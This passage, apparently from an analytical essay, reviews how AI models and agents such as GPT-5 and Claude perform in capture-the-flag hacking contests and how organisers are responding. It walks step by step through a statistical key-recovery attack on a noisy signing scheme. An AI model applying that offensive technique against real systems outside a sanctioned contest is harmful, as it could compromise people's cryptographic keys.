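| ASIS CTF qualifier | 96.29 | 25th of 368 |
| CorCTF | 82.00 | 49th of 474 |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 36.65 | 43rd of 518 |

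The ASIS weight is close to PlaidCTF's 100, which puts the two contests in the same class by reputation, if not necessarily by difficulty.

The researchers used a minimal harness. They either pasted a challenge into ChatGPT with a short prompt asking for a full solution, or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a solution from ChatGPT failed, they showed it the error message and it fixed the mistake in one attempt. A person passed files and errors back and forth, but the study doesn't describe anyone suggesting how to attack a challenge.

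At ASIS, GPT-5 finished ahead of about 93% of the teams that solved at least one challenge, and it was in the top three for a third of the contest. It finished between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. This result is probably less impressive than it sounds, because strong teams sometimes enter with only a few members, as some seem to have done at PlaidCTF in 2024.

GPT-5 solved ten challenges in total across the three contests. At least one was at CorCTF and one at snakeCTF, so it solved at most eight at ASIS. Three contests like these normally have dozens of challenges between them, so GPT-5 most likely left the majority unsolved. Reworr and colleagues analyse three of the solves: two cryptography challenges and one that combined reverse engineering with controlling a simulated power supply. None is a binary exploitation challenge, the category that agents found hardest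 in a 2026 benchmark of ten models that Shapira summarises.

One of the cryptography challenges, Empties, gives an idea of the level. Players got 19 signed messages and the source code of the signing scheme, and had to recover the secret key. The scheme computed

signature = noise ⊕ (key ⊛ hash)

where each item is a string of 21,481 bits. The hash is a fingerprint of the message. The operation ⊛ combines shifted copies of the key, one for each 1 in the hash, and ⊕ flips a bit wherever the noise has a 1. Perfectly random noise would hide the key completely. GPT-5's attack worked because the noise wasn't perfectly random:

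1. Each hash has only 40 ones, so every bit of the key affects 40 known positions in each signature. Over 19 messages, that gives 760 readings of each key bit.
2. The noise and the other key bits can flip a reading. Together they do so about 42% of the time. At 50%, the readings would carry no information.
3. GPT-5 added up the 760 readings for each key bit. If the key bit is 0, the total should be about 319, and if it is 1, about 441. Chance moves the total by only about 14 in a typical case, so the two are easy to tell apart.

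GPT-5 solved the challenge in 35 minutes. The fastest human team took 25 minutes and the median solver nearly six hours, but those times are counted from the challenge's release, and teams may have worked on something else first. Only 32 of the 368 teams solved it. The solution required much more than recognising a standard trick. But everything a solver needed was in the source code and the messages, so GPT-5 never had to work out how an unfamiliar compiled program behaved.

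### DEF CON in 2025 and 2026

Claude scored zero in the DEF CON qualifier in April 2025. At the final that August, according to Include Security, teams solved two challenges with major help from language models, but the models weren't much use on the rest. DEF CON describes one solve in which the human players had little to do at the end. Sampriti, of the team Blue Water, didn't know the team's agent had completed a challenge until a judge told them they had won. One of the world's best teams had set up that agent, so the result doesn't show what a model would have done with an ordinary harness. DEF CON's organisers wrote that they expected such solves to be normal in 2026.

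The 2026 qualifier was probably the closest substitute for a new PlaidCTF. It was an open online jeopardy contest, and some of PlaidCTF's team helped organise it. But the rules allowed AI only if people led the work, so the scoreboard has no official result for an AI playing alone.

CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) is a player's account from a Brazilian team that came 28th of 686 with 20 solves. One challenge the team missed, night-owl, was a 20-second radio recording from an imaginary classroom quiz system. The team correctly picked out 68 short tones. An agent fitted them to a neat grid of 32 frequencies, and for a while the players believed the grid was right. When they ran out of ideas, they had agents try decoding the tones in many ways, including as hidden student numbers and substitution ciphers, but none produced readable text.

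Another team worked out that each of nearly 256 tones stood directly for a character, and found the flag by discarding everything except lowercase letters and underscores. The Brazilian players had assumed that a quiz system would record who gave each answer, and they thought the challenge was poor because its story misled them. The challenge fits the Organizers players' view that guesswork is hard for AI, but the Brazilian players found it hard too.

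The challenges at the August 2026 final included a custom computer architecture and a programming language made of bird emoji, according to Georgia Tech. Their novelty should have made them harder for AI, but Georgia Tech doesn't say how well AI performed on them.

In April 2026, Include Security judged that AI still couldn't solve most challenges by itself at DEF CON or at hxp, another very hard contest, though it reported that agents could apparently solve hxp's cryptography challenges on their own in December 2025. Newer models have come out since then. The kabir.au essay also accepts that AI doesn't solve everything at DEF CON, an admission made more credible by the essay's wider argument that AI has overrun the format. The essay responds that few people reach the DEF CON finals and that agents could take over the easier qualifiers that lead to them.

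### Easier contests

There is much less doubt about the easier open contests. At BSidesSF in 2026, 16 teams solved everything, and even the least-solved challenge had 25 solves. Include Security's player put each challenge in its own folder, started a copy of Claude Code there, and told it to solve the challenge and keep track of its progress. With a $100-a-month subscription and occasional steering, this method solved nearly every challenge, but far too slowly to reach the top ten.

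Veria Labs used an agent that ran several models on each challenge at once. Small models finished the easy challenges quickly, while Claude Opus 4.6 worked slowly on the difficult ones. A coordinator model passed useful discoveries to any copy that got stuck. Veria Labs says its agent solved all 52 challenges. In CTFtime's standings, as Shapira reports them, the team placed first of 688, tied on points with the 15 other teams that solved every challenge. The standings don't show how much the people on the team contributed.

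kabir.au describes the change from a player's side. After GPT-4, a single prompt could solve many medium challenges, but hard ones were mostly safe. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones, and it became easy to start one copy per challenge and leave them running for the first hour. The author then found that GPT-5.5 could solve, from one prompt, some of the hardest binary exploitation challenges on Hack The Box's practice site. These included "leakless" ones, in which the program doesn't reveal a memory address to the attacker. At the 2025 DEF CON final, leaking an address had been an essential step in solving Jukebooox.

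The essay is one experienced player's testimony, without logs or counts of failed attempts, though it agrees with Include Security's account of BSidesSF. It claims only that GPT-5.5 can solve much of what a smaller organiser could realistically produce, which doesn't imply that the model would solve every PlaidCTF challenge.

### When people still beat AI

NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, compared teams using AI with human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that one human team solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32.

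Shapira counts 958 human-only teams and 120 with AI, which weakens the headline result. With eight times as many teams, the human-only side had a better chance of producing one exceptional score. Across all active teams, those with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate, and among the top 5% they solved them at about 1.7 times the rate. The AI teams included people, so the contest didn't test whether AI could do the work alone.

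Anthropic entered a nearly autonomous team in a 2026 college cyberdefence contest. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the team used up to 32 agents against teams of eight students and came seventh of 11. Defending a network differs from solving PlaidCTF challenges, but Claude's successors evidently did not beat good students at everything.

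### What a mixed scoreboard measures

Another challenge from the 2026 DEF CON qualifier shows why it's hard to divide the credit. Players received photographs of paper strips printed with network traffic that was missing an eight-character login code. Many members of the Brazilian team typed in the strips by hand. One player realised that the traffic's checksum, a number computed from the whole message, also depended on the missing characters. The calculation needed an exact timestamp, which an agent, when asked, correctly worked out from other parts of the traffic. That cut about 4.3 billion possible codes to 34,800, few enough to test. The scoreboard recorded the players' and the agent's work as a single solve.

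Hack The Box had the same problem in its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, where 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent. The best teams may have been the first to adopt agents, so this doesn't show that agents caused their high rankings. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but players could also have submitted flags that an AI found. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, compared with three in 2025. According to Help Net Security, the challenges had also changed, and the data can't separate the causes of the increase.

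Even the human scores from 2025 reflect some help from AI. Include Security's player remembers that nearly half the people in the room at BSidesSF that year had ChatGPT open. Reworr and colleagues saw at least a quarter of participants using AI at another event. So some of the teams that GPT-5 beat at ASIS were probably using AI too.

According to kabir.au, many strong teams, including TheHackersCrew, have stopped playing or now send far fewer people. A top-10% finish in 2026 may therefore mean beating fewer experts and more automated teams than the same finish in 2025.

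### How organisers have responded

Some organisers have banned AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids every use of language models, including code completion, but allows translation software. The organisers considered allowing only free models or only chat windows, but wanted a rule that everyone would understand and that better free models wouldn't undermine. They say they won't enforce it, because players can run models on their own computers. They trust players to comply, as they already do with the rule against sharing flags.

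Ten teams played the 2026 final in person under a ban on AI. EPFL (2026), the Swiss university that hosts the contest, quotes several players who enjoyed it. It also quotes an organiser who calls it the first major open CTF with a full ban. RITSEC's organisers banned AI in 2026 too, and sylvie.fyi describes preparations to enforce the rule. UMassCTF (2026) set up a separate "Old Fashioned" division for teams that felt forced to use agents to keep up.

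Bans on AI keep AI companies off the scoreboard, but they could allow a better test. If players kept to the rule, the results would give a baseline for humans working without AI, and a company could run its model separately on the same challenges before anyone published solutions.

The security company OtterSec prefers to change the contests and has committed $100,000 to new formats. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) argues that once AI can solve nearly every jeopardy challenge, teams differ only in luck and how much computing they can afford. Debono also argues that harder challenges would help only until the next model came out, and would make contests less fun for people. Some contests have made the hardest challenges worth far more, so that one solve by a human could decide the result, but Debono expects that to stop working as models improve.

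Debono would rather score teams on how well they do against one another. In June 2026 he ran a challenge built around a shooting game, in which teams had to reverse engineer the game and its network messages, then write cheats and bots to beat other players. Teams could use AI. They took different approaches, and he thinks the ranking reflected their effort well. He doesn't yet know how to do the same for binary exploitation, web or cryptography challenges.
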